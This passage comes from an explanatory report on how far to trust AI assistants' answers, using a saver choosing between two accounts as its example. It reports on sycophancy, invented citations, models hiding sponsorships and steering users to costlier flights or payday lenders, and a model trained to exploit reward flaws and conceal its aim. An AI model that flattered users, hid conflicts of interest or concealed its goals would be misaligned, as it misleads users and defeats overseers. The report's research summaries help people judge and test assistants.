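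The order of the percentages can still be useful when their size is not. If one picks a problem that Sol Ultra solved and one that it did not, there is a 71% chance that it gave the solved one the higher probability, compared with 50% by chance. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A user with ten rates to look up could ask the assistant how sure it is of each and look up the least certain ones first. This won't always help. Sánchez reports that in another of his tests, where models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

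### Refusals to answer

When a human adviser says "I don't know", they are usually admitting ignorance, and their willingness to admit it makes their other answers more believable. A model can refuse for other reasons. In most refusals on the book questions in *ConfidenceBench*, the models declined to reproduce the text because of copyright, even though they might have known the answer.

Models also differ in how they handle doubt. In that test, Anthropic's models and the Gemini 3 models almost never refused to answer, and stated a low confidence percentage instead. The models in the British public services test also hardly ever declined, so users can infer little from the fact that an assistant has answered.

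An answer can be less reliable if the model gave it only because it had to stop searching. In Sánchez's document test, each model had a search limit and had to answer on reaching it. With many irrelevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the limit in 20% of its attempts. It was right in 44% of those, compared with 88% when it answered sooner. Claude Fable 5 reached the limit in 55% of attempts and was right in 72% of those, compared with 87% when it answered sooner. The other four models rarely or never reached the limit. Harder questions probably needed more searching, which would explain much of the difference in accuracy.

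If the assistant says it can't find account B's rate, a saver may ask for its best guess, but that would replace a useful warning with a number that looks like any other. Similarly, ChatGPT invented an account of the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis after Magnus asked, in a different way, a question it had declined to answer.

### Explanations

A human adviser who can explain why one account is better than another probably understands both. A language model's explanation is much weaker evidence of understanding, because it can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. It may still help a reader spot a mistake.

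*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and most participants lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions themselves. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which got between 50% and 63% of the selected questions right.

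Participants who saw the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. On the exam questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

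The researchers then varied the explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and ranged from a bare statement of about 9 words to roughly 100 words. Participants gave lower estimates when the model sounded less sure. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making them any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the hedge matched the model's internal probability, people's judgements were noticeably better. Participants could evidently use hedges that reflected the model's internal probability, but the usual explanations didn't provide them.

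These models are old, but the findings about people may stay relevant longer than the accuracy figures, because today's models also write long, fluent explanations.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) describes a smaller experiment that compared several kinds of explanation. Five groups of 25 high school graduates saw problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

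| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown, and this is its clearest result. Written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, and arguments on both sides lowered it by 7. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce the first difference and could also produce the second. Arguments on both sides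 are therefore promising but unproven. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct.

People were also poor judges of which explanations showed how the model had reached its answer. They called the one-sided explanation helpful for this 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had finished. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found R1's reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

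### Visible reasoning

A model's visible reasoning often affects its answer on questions with several steps, but it does not necessarily show what produced that answer. It can therefore be a less reliable guide than a student's written working, which looks similar and gives the teacher a fair idea of how the student reached the answer.

The model may have reached its answer before writing the steps, as the experiments on recall questions suggested. Even when it hasn't, the text doesn't show the internal calculations that produced each word. Training that rewards a correct final answer doesn't specifically encourage the model to mention everything that influenced that answer. If an operator's instruction favoured account A, for example, the reasoning could discuss interest rates at length and never mention the instruction.

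Users may not see a model's original reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) notes that products often hide it, show a summary by a smaller model, or display only labels such as "evaluating". Developers with full access also have trouble monitoring the reasoning, and OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that this had become harder with that model.

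Lack and colleagues explain why such text can still lead people to defer. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, so users begin to describe the system as thinking, and it comes to seem like something that could make a judgement for them. The researchers don't believe this is enough to cause deference, since people wouldn't ask just anyone who can think to interpret a contract. Users must also regard the system as better informed or more capable than themselves. Chatbots combine computers' long-standing reputation for precision and objectivity with apparently human understanding. Users may then assume that a system that reasons well about one thing will reason well about others.

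The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment, but it cites some suggestive cases. In one earlier study, an AI system's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants said that "the model must know something I don't". In another, a language model's explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice about skin conditions, while experienced doctors resisted it better. The results from Palod and colleagues are less alarming, since showing people the full reasoning did not make them accept more wrong answers than showing them no explanation.

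Lack and colleagues add that even a faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer might not lead users to reject the answer. They recommend discouraging users from asking models for reasons at all. This goes too far when users can check the reasons. If the reasoning includes the line £10,000 × 1.042 × 1.042 = £10,857.64, the saver can confirm it on a calculator. The calculation then supports the answer whether or not the model used it to reach that answer. It doesn't show that B pays 4.2%, or that the assistant has considered everything relevant.

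### Citations

When an adviser cites a bank's terms, the adviser has presumably read them, and the client can read them too. A model may cite a source that doesn't exist, one that doesn't support the claim, or one that supports the claim but is a poor source.

Researchers have measured invented sources the most. *GhostCite* (2026) collected 331,809 academic citations from language models and could not verify 50.3% of them. A manual check of 400 of these failures found that 392 were invalid, so few of the failures were mistakes by the method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that *GhostCite* covered 13 models and 40 research fields, with rates from 14% to 95%, so the 50% average is a poor guide to any particular assistant. The requests were also for academic references, which are harder to get right than a link to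 a bank's website.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often with real authors' names on invented titles, much like the book that Bard cited. The paper also cites evidence that models invent more references on subjects with little coverage in their training data.

Models that can search the web have less need to recall references, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that they still invent citations. A dead link doesn't prove that a citation was invented, because real pages also disappear. The paper cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible.

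Figures are harder to find for citations of real sources that don't support the claim, but Sánchez's document test gives some idea. In its easier version, the folder contained only the documents needed for the answer, so any file a model cited was relevant. The six models still got between 11% and 17% of the questions wrong. Misread sources may not explain all of these errors, because some questions required combining facts from several documents and the automatic marking may have rejected a few good answers. But the test shows that a relevant citation can accompany a wrong answer fairly often. Sánchez also describes an incident outside the test in which Claude Fable 5 put invented claims alongside accurate tables of numbers. A saver who checked a few of the numbers against the source could easily have believed the invented claims too.

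Poor sources are the least measured of the three because, as Marchal and colleagues observed, most current tests check only whether a claim traces back to its source. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points, but he could not tell how often a model had chosen the wrong document and how often it had failed to find or understand the right one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a 2025 study of GPT-4o in which about 90% of the real references were among the top 10% most cited papers in their fields. Highly cited papers are often good, but they may be out of date or not the best source for a specific claim.

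Users seldom look closely enough to notice these failures. Lack and colleagues cite 2026 research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw a Google AI Overview, the summary above the search results, clicked a link to verify it. They also cite a study of citations as evidence that supporting material can increase trust even when it is random. A link to an old page about the deposit protection limit would probably make ChatGPT's outdated figure more convincing to most savers.

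## Whose interests the answer serves

An assistant can state both interest rates correctly, link to the banks' own pages and still recommend account A because someone other than the saver benefits. Human advisers do this too, and Goldman's figures on sponsored drug reports suggest they can do it without lying.

An answer can steer a reader by saying something false, such as that A's bonus rate is permanent, or by leaving something out, such as B or the fact that A's bonus ends. Checking each statement can expose a falsehood but not an omission.

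Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, make a similar distinction using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Under one rule, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack good evidence for. Under the others, they should be relevant, clear and neither too brief nor too long. An assistant can follow the first rule and still break the others, for example by hiding a product's flaw or recommending something the user didn't ask about. Under American consumer law, a ranking that looks objective may also count as deceptive if it hides that companies paid for their places.

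### Sycophancy

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people may rate an answer higher because it agrees with them. Training then makes the assistant more likely to agree with a user, whether or not the user is right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had weakened the part that limited sycophancy.

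Other models flatter users too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. If people approved of 40 actions in 100, for example, the models would approve of about 60. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

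In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the AI more, as Cheng and colleagues had reported in a 2025 preprint.

A model that gives in to users on facts is a greater danger to a saver. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions about common misconceptions, then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a different answer. Under this pressure, the model's accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions and 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason.

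A model can also sound as if it has changed its answer when it hasn't. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put 210 questions to 14 models, then challenged the answers with 2,310 scripted replies, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Across the 32,340 responses, the models validated the user 85% of the time but kept their original claim 65% of the time. A third of the responses contained an apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim. A saver who reads "You're right, I apologise" therefore needs to check whether the rate or the recommendation has changed.

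The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small and older model, did so in 40%. About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so most challenges to them disputed a true statement. Pritchard's remark about quick retractions did not cover this case, and the results suggest that some models are much better than others at standing by true statements. However, each conversation contained only one challenge, and two human markers agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of the replies they both read.

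When giving advice, the models kept their recommendations less often if they were told they weren't qualified to advise, and more often if their evidence was questioned. In financial advice, 33% of replies deferred to someone else, often by suggesting a professional adviser. That may be sensible, but the saver still doesn't know whether the original recommendation was any good.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on ratings. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters reward confident, complete answers, so models learn to seem sincere rather than to have evidence for what they say. In one of his examples, a model with no access to a clock gives the exact time in Tokyo and, only after the user objects, admits that it can't know the time. His argument is philosophical, and he reports no experiment on training.

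*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. After training on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of flattery in personal advice, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after pre-training, 74.5% after the example conversations and 73.7% after preference training. Later stages sometimes mattered more; for instance, OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 79.6% after the example conversations to 93.5% at the end of training. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, so the big commercial assistants may have developed differently.

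*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that raters had a weak preference for agreement. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. In a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. When the user had made a mistaken moral claim, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23 points, while the international raters slightly favoured disagreement. How much a model agrees with users therefore seems to depend on which raters developers ask and how, as well as on the example conversations they choose.

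The same study found that 14 models wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often when the researchers placed a profile of the user directly before the question. An assistant that remembers that a saver likes high starting rates may be more likely to approve of account A. Users can remove this information by turning off the assistant's memory or asking without logging in.

### Advertising and commissions

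Companies already sell advertising around AI answers. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Google added ads to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025. OpenAI began a trial in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised ad revenue within six weeks.

A sponsor's influence on an answer is a greater worry than an advertisement beside it. In the sponsored-flight experiment mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues tested how models handle such influence by giving 23 of them the role of a flight-booking assistant whose company earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheaper one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers varied the sponsoring airlines at random, so a bias toward particular airlines could not explain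 the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In another experiment the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored flight |
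|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Of these five models, Claude was the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight but also the least likely to disclose a sponsorship. A user who knew only one of these figures would misjudge the other.

The models steered users by choosing which facts to present. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. On average the models concealed the sponsorship in 65% of cases and the price in 21%, and some, such as Grok, nearly always described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for.

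*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment on ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. GPT-4o classified the open models' replies and counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight. Two other models classified the same replies and got 65% and 71%, so the exact rates are less trustworthy than the comparisons between conditions.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model seems to have responded much more to whether the customer could afford the more expensive sponsored flight than to what the company would earn. A saver who mentions a large lump sum might get a different recommendation from one who mentions a small one.

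The models did worst when the user was in financial distress. The researchers told them to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The count relied on keywords, so it may include a few answers that warned against these lenders. Wu and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.1 recommended a payday loan 71% of the time.

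An ordinary accuracy test could miss all this, because a model can favour a sponsor's flights and still solve mathematics problems just as well. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a model to include advertisements lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

Future advertising may be harder to detect. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes letting advertisers pay to alter the activity of selected artificial neurons inside a model. Altering more neurons makes the brand more prominent in the model's answers. The proposed pricing would discourage changes that make answers much worse, but the model would have no instructions about sponsors that a user could ask it to ignore.

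These experiments show how models behave when asked to favour a sponsor. The researchers wrote those instructions themselves, so the results are not evidence that any popular assistant receives them.

### Instructions from the operator

The business that deploys an assistant, called the operator, can give it instructions that users don't see. Developers train models to give these instructions priority over users' messages. This is often harmless or helpful, as when a bank tells its assistant to discuss only banking. But a saver who asks that assistant which account suits them may hear only about the bank's own accounts. The bank didn't mention other banks or tell the assistant to mislead anyone, but its instruction can still keep their accounts out of the answer.

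Operators can also change how readily a model gives way under pressure. In Naveed and Fain's test, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under pressure was 8.7% with instructions to put agreement and validation first, even at the expense of accuracy, compared with 81.9% under different instructions. A shop might want a very agreeable assistant without intending to deceive anyone.

A well-meaning operator can't always fix the problem with better instructions. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently in over 90% of trials. In the later replication, the same kind of instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

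### The developer's slant

A developer chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward and writes the standing instructions for its own app, so its views or business interests can affect every answer. In July 2025, for example, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering contested political questions. xAI said the model had tried to match the company's views, and it changed the model's instructions. Even if Grok had quoted everything it found in such a search correctly, its choice of where to look would still have slanted the answer.

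A commercial slant could affect a saver more. A developer that partnered with a bank, or sold financial products itself, would have a reason to prefer answers that sent customers to the bank or to its own products. The saver would find it hard to tell this slant from the model's ordinary habits, because models from different developers behave differently for many reasons. Alnasser and colleagues found that models from Chinese developers kept their claims 76% of the time when challenged, compared with 58% for models from American developers. They do not treat this as a cultural difference, because the models also differed in size, design and training, and models from the same country varied a great deal.

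### Material planted for models to repeat

When an assistant searches the web, anyone who publishes a page may influence its answer. Businesses now write pages to get AI systems to recommend them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how well this works on three commercial models, using a range of skincare products.

When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A rival could overcome this with a customer rating less than 0.1 stars higher. Authoritative marketing language, including invented claims of clinical evidence, could also overcome it, and had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. When every brand used the same technique, each gained almost nothing from it, but brands that didn't use it received no recommendations at all. Similarly, a model might not recommend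 a bank's good account if the bank's website doesn't use these techniques.

Political groups plant material too. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. NewsGuard asked about claims the network had spread, so the figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot repeats propaganda in ordinary use. It does suggest that planted pages have more influence on subjects that few other sites cover. A small building society's account could be such a subject, since the saver's assistant might find only the society's own page and one promotional article.

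Even if the assistant has no stake in an answer, it can faithfully report a page planted by someone who does. Citing that page correctly makes the answer look better supported.

### Aims that nobody intended

Training rewards whatever the developer measures, so a model may learn to pursue the measurement instead of what the developer wanted. For example, a developer that wants helpful answers but rewards approval may get a sycophantic model that seeks approval instead. Models could also learn other aims that are stranger and harder to predict.

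In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train such models, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover its aim. Three succeeded. The fourth, the only team without access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. It could only converse with the model, and a saver who consults a model is in the same position. The experiment shows how hard such an aim is to find, but it doesn't show how common such aims are, because the researchers put this one there on purpose.

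GPT-5.1's response to the instruction to serve only the customer may be a milder case. Neither the customer nor the operator had asked for more sponsored flights. The most likely explanation is that mentioning the conflict of interest drew the model's attention to the sponsors, but an outsider can't be sure. If an assistant recommends account A and no advertiser, operator or planted page explains why, the cause might be ordinary error or something the model learned in training.

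### Why honesty needs its own test

A model that states a wrong rate may have the wrong information, or it may have the right information and state something else. An accuracy test doesn't distinguish these cases, but an honesty test can, because it compares what a model states with what it appears to represent internally as true.

The MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in March 2025, tests whether models lie under pressure. Testers ask a model about a fact in several neutral ways to find the answer it gives consistently. They then pressure it to say something else, for instance by having it write on behalf of a company that would benefit. If the model contradicts its neutral answers, they count this as a lie. They score accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. Larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty.

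Suppose bank B pays 4.2%. Testers ask a model for B's rate, first with a neutral prompt and then with an instruction to promote one of the banks.

| Rate stated neutrally | Rate stated under the instruction | Final answer accurate? | Final answer honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 4.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 4.2% | 3.7% | No | No |
| 3.7% | 3.7% | No | Yes |
| 3.7% | 4.2% | Yes | No |

The model in the last row would pass an accuracy test, although its answer contradicted what it represented as true and was right by luck. The test would fail the model in the third row, which has no honesty problem but needs better information. The method assumes that consistent neutral answers reveal what the model represents as true, which is reasonable but not certain.

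Honesty tests of this kind can't detect when an assistant steers users by choosing which facts to mention. If it gives both rates correctly but leaves out that A's bonus ends, it doesn't contradict anything it said before. An unqualified statement can also mislead users about how certain the model is. In another of DeVilling's examples, a model that is 60% sure when the steam engine was invented gives the date as 1712 without qualification.

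### Tests a user can run

A saver can't inspect the assistant's training or hidden instructions, but they can change the question and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. The test works better if they ask each version in a new conversation with memory turned off, and ask it two or three times.

The easiest test is to ask without revealing an opinion. "I like the look of account A, is it a good choice?" invites agreement, while "Which of these accounts earns more over five years?" does not. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which wording the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy. Neutral wording removes one reason for the assistant to favour A, but it doesn't counter the influence of a sponsor or operator that wants A recommended to everyone.

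The saver can then ask in two separate conversations, saying in one that they are leaning towards A and in the other that they are leaning towards B. If the assistant recommends whichever account they mention, its recommendation is little help in choosing between them. Challenging a single answer is a cruder version of this test, because a model may back down even when it is right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes an earlier experiment in which the question "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. An assistant that recommends A both times isn't necessarily independent, because it may have a standing instruction to recommend A rather than good reasons.

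To check whether a bank's name affects the recommendation, the saver can describe the terms of both accounts, then ask again with the names swapped. If the assistant recommends A's terms under either name, the terms are probably driving the recommendation. If it keeps choosing the same bank, the name probably is. This test works best when the accounts are nearly equal, because in Chu and Hou's experiment a small difference in ratings was enough to hide the preference for famous brands. Web search should be off during the test, or the assistant may find the real terms and notice the swap. The test can still miss the problem in the saver's case. If the saver doesn't know that A's bonus ends, they will leave that out of both descriptions, and the assistant may recommend A's terms each time because they look better.

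Asking what the answer left out is more promising. The saver could ask which other accounts the assistant considered, what conditions apply to each, and what would make A a bad choice. *Just Ask for a Table* tested a similar request for flights. When users asked for a neutral comparison table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the open models and from 53% to none in the two OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser only reduced the open models' rate to 20%.

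The table may not explain the whole reduction, because the request also told the models to choose by price. An instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, without any table, reduced the open models' rate to 2.4%. Price was the right thing to compare because the two flights were otherwise similar. But a saver who asked for the account with the highest rate would be directed to A. A better request names what matters to the saver, such as the balance after each of the next five years, including any change in the rate. If A pays 4.5% for one year and 2.25% afterwards, and B pays 4.2% throughout, £10,000 would grow to about £11,423 in A and £12,284 in B after five years, so the table would make the omission obvious.

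Even a good table leaves out any accounts that the assistant doesn't find or won't mention. If the operator's instructions exclude other banks, asking the assistant what is missing may produce another incomplete list. Checking the table against an independent comparison site would help, although such sites can earn commission too.

The saver should also check who pays the operator. The assistant's reply is weak evidence, because it may lack this information or have instructions not to discuss it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models usually didn't mention a sponsorship without being asked. The operator's website is a better place to look for commissions, partnerships and advertising rules. The pages the assistant cites may also belong to companies that earn money from new customers. A payment may not have influenced the answer, and sycophancy or an unintended aim can affect an answer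 without any payment.

If the assistant passes all five tests, the saver has good evidence that the recommendation doesn't depend on their own opinion or on the bank's name. They have less evidence that it is complete, because only the question about omissions tests that directly.

### How far developers' own interests protect users

Developers have reasons to make answers serve the user. People can switch to another assistant if one keeps giving them bad advice, and many pay for subscriptions that developers would not want to lose. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days of complaints about flattery. *Just Ask for a Table* also argues that comparison sites will limit how much sponsors can overcharge, as they did with air fares, because checking a price is so easy.

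OpenAI promised in its January 2026 advertising principles that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, that they will appear separately and be clearly labeled, and that advertisers won't see users' conversations. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising and of advertisers' influence.

These commitments give users some reason for trust, because a company that broke one would risk public embarrassment and possibly legal trouble. A saver using ChatGPT or Claude directly has more reason for confidence than one using an unknown company's free financial assistant. But a promise about a developer's own app doesn't bind every business that builds a product on the same model. It also doesn't protect against planted pages or sycophancy, and the developer can change it.

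Competition protects users only from failures they notice. Anyone who used GPT-4o could see its flattery, but a saver who chose A would discover that they had lost about £860 over five years only if they compared it with an account they never opened. The harm from a payday loan is easier to notice, but a person who urgently needs money may have no time to compare lenders.

Users may not reward accuracy even when they experience it. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with versions of their assistant, and 198 others use those versions to get feedback on emails. Participants found the version instructed to prioritise accuracy less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used. A developer that relied on satisfaction ratings could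 therefore make its assistant less accurate under pressure without the ratings revealing it.

In the same study, people did not rate the openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This is somewhat reassuring, because a developer would apparently gain little approval by making a model like this more flattering, though it could lose some by removing the flattery the model already has.

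## Deciding whether to act on, check or set aside an answer

Suppose the assistant recommends account B, and the saver thinks there is a 95% chance that this is good advice. They could act on it, check it first, or set it aside and leave their money where it is. The best choice depends on how much they would gain if the advice is right, how much they would lose if it is wrong, and how much trouble it is to check.

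For this decision, an answer is right if following it would leave the saver better off. An answer that recommends A without mentioning that A's bonus ends is therefore wrong, even if every statement in it is true.

### The threshold for acting

Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a right answer, *c* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the answer is right, which the saver can estimate from tests on similar questions. Setting the answer aside counts as zero. On average, acting is then worth

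*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers follows the same rule.

Suppose the saver's money is already in a decent account, and that moving it to the right account would gain them £10, while moving it to the wrong one would lose them £90 in interest and exit charges. The threshold is 90/(10 + 90), or 90%. If the answer is 95% likely to be right, acting on it is worth an average of 0.95 × £10 − 0.05 × £90 = £5. At 85%, acting would lose an average of £5, so the saver should ignore the answer even though it is very probably right. If they had £90 to gain and £10 to lose, the threshold would be only 10%, and even a poor source would be worth following.

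The idea comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula with different letters. Its threshold is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who doesn't.

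Doctors don't always follow the calculated threshold. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed tuberculosis studies in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. Calculations in those studies put the threshold at about 2–3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability of having the disease was below 20–50%. A threshold of 2–3% implies that treating a sick patient does 32 to 49 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. The doctors' thresholds imply that it does 1 to 4 times as much.

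One possible reason is that doctors mind causing a death through unnecessary treatment more than allowing one by withholding treatment. A saver might similarly mind losing £90 by following a chatbot more than missing out on £90 by ignoring it. The saver can allow for this by giving losses more weight, as Djulbegovic and colleagues do for patients who weigh harms and benefits differently. If each pound lost counts double, *c* rises to 180 and the threshold to 94.7%, so an answer that is 95% likely to be right is only just worth acting on.

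The saver should not count the chance of error twice. If the answer seems unlikely to be wrong, the probability already reflects that, so the saver should not also reduce the £90 loss to £45. Doctors can make a similar mistake. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because the outcome then enters both the probability and the harm.

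### What a check is worth

Now suppose the saver can find out for certain whether the answer is right, using time and effort worth *k*. They spend *k* every time, gain *b* when the answer is right, and avoid the loss when it is wrong. Checking is therefore worth *pb* − *k*.

Checking is better than acting unchecked if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *k*, because the check saves *c* whenever the answer is wrong. In the saver's case, (1 − *p*)*c* is 0.05 × £90, or £4.50. If the check costs them £1 of effort, checking is worth £8.50 and acting without it only £5. If it costs £5, checking is worth £4.50 and they should act without it. Checking is better than setting the answer aside if *pb* is greater than *k*, so there is little point in checking an answer that is probably useless.

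Under these two conditions, the saver should check when the probability that the answer is right falls within a certain range. That range is 10% to about 99% if a check costs £1, and 50% to about 94% if it costs £5. Above £9, checking is never worthwhile, and the saver should act on the answer if it is more than 90% likely to be right and ignore it otherwise.

Pauker and Kassirer likewise divided patients into those to leave untreated, those to test and those to treat at once. De Rooij and colleagues found that testing stable hospital patients with HIV for tuberculosis was worthwhile when the probability of disease was between about 8% and 97%. They based this range on doctors' decisions about imaginary patients and the accuracy of a common test.

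Real checks make mistakes. Suppose one accepts 95% of right answers and wrongly accepts 20% of wrong ones. At a cost of £1 it is worth

0.95 × 0.95 × £10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × £90 − £1 = £7.13

to the saver, compared with £8.50 for a perfect check. If this check were free, it would be useful for probabilities between about 65% and 99%. The £1 cost narrows the range to between 69% and 98%.

A check is worth nothing if the saver would do the same thing whatever it showed. If they have already decided to keep their money where it is until the spring, looking up B's rate today may satisfy their curiosity, but the rate may change before they can use it. Language models also run checks of this kind. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models could pay to test one of two collaborators before a task, knowing that only one of the two might later be replaced. Not testing was the best choice in 32 of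 74 scenarios. The models ran 108 unnecessary tests, 107 of them on the collaborator that was going to stay. They learned more about that collaborator, but the results could not change what they should do next.

When a thorough check takes too many resources to run on every answer, a lighter check can identify which answers need it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) found that a system that thoroughly checked only a small fraction of its answers could reason almost as well as one that thoroughly checked them all. The paper's guarantees apply to average error rates over many answers, so they don't show that any particular answer is safe to rely on without the thorough check.

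The saver's figures show how this can work. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are right. The saver takes a quick look at each one, at a cost of 50p, and doubts four of the five wrong answers and ten of the right ones. The saver then spends £5 thoroughly checking each of these 14 and acts on the other 86, one of which is wrong. On average this is worth £7.40 per answer, compared with £5 for acting on everything and £4.50 for thoroughly checking everything.

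### Adding the chance that the answer is steered

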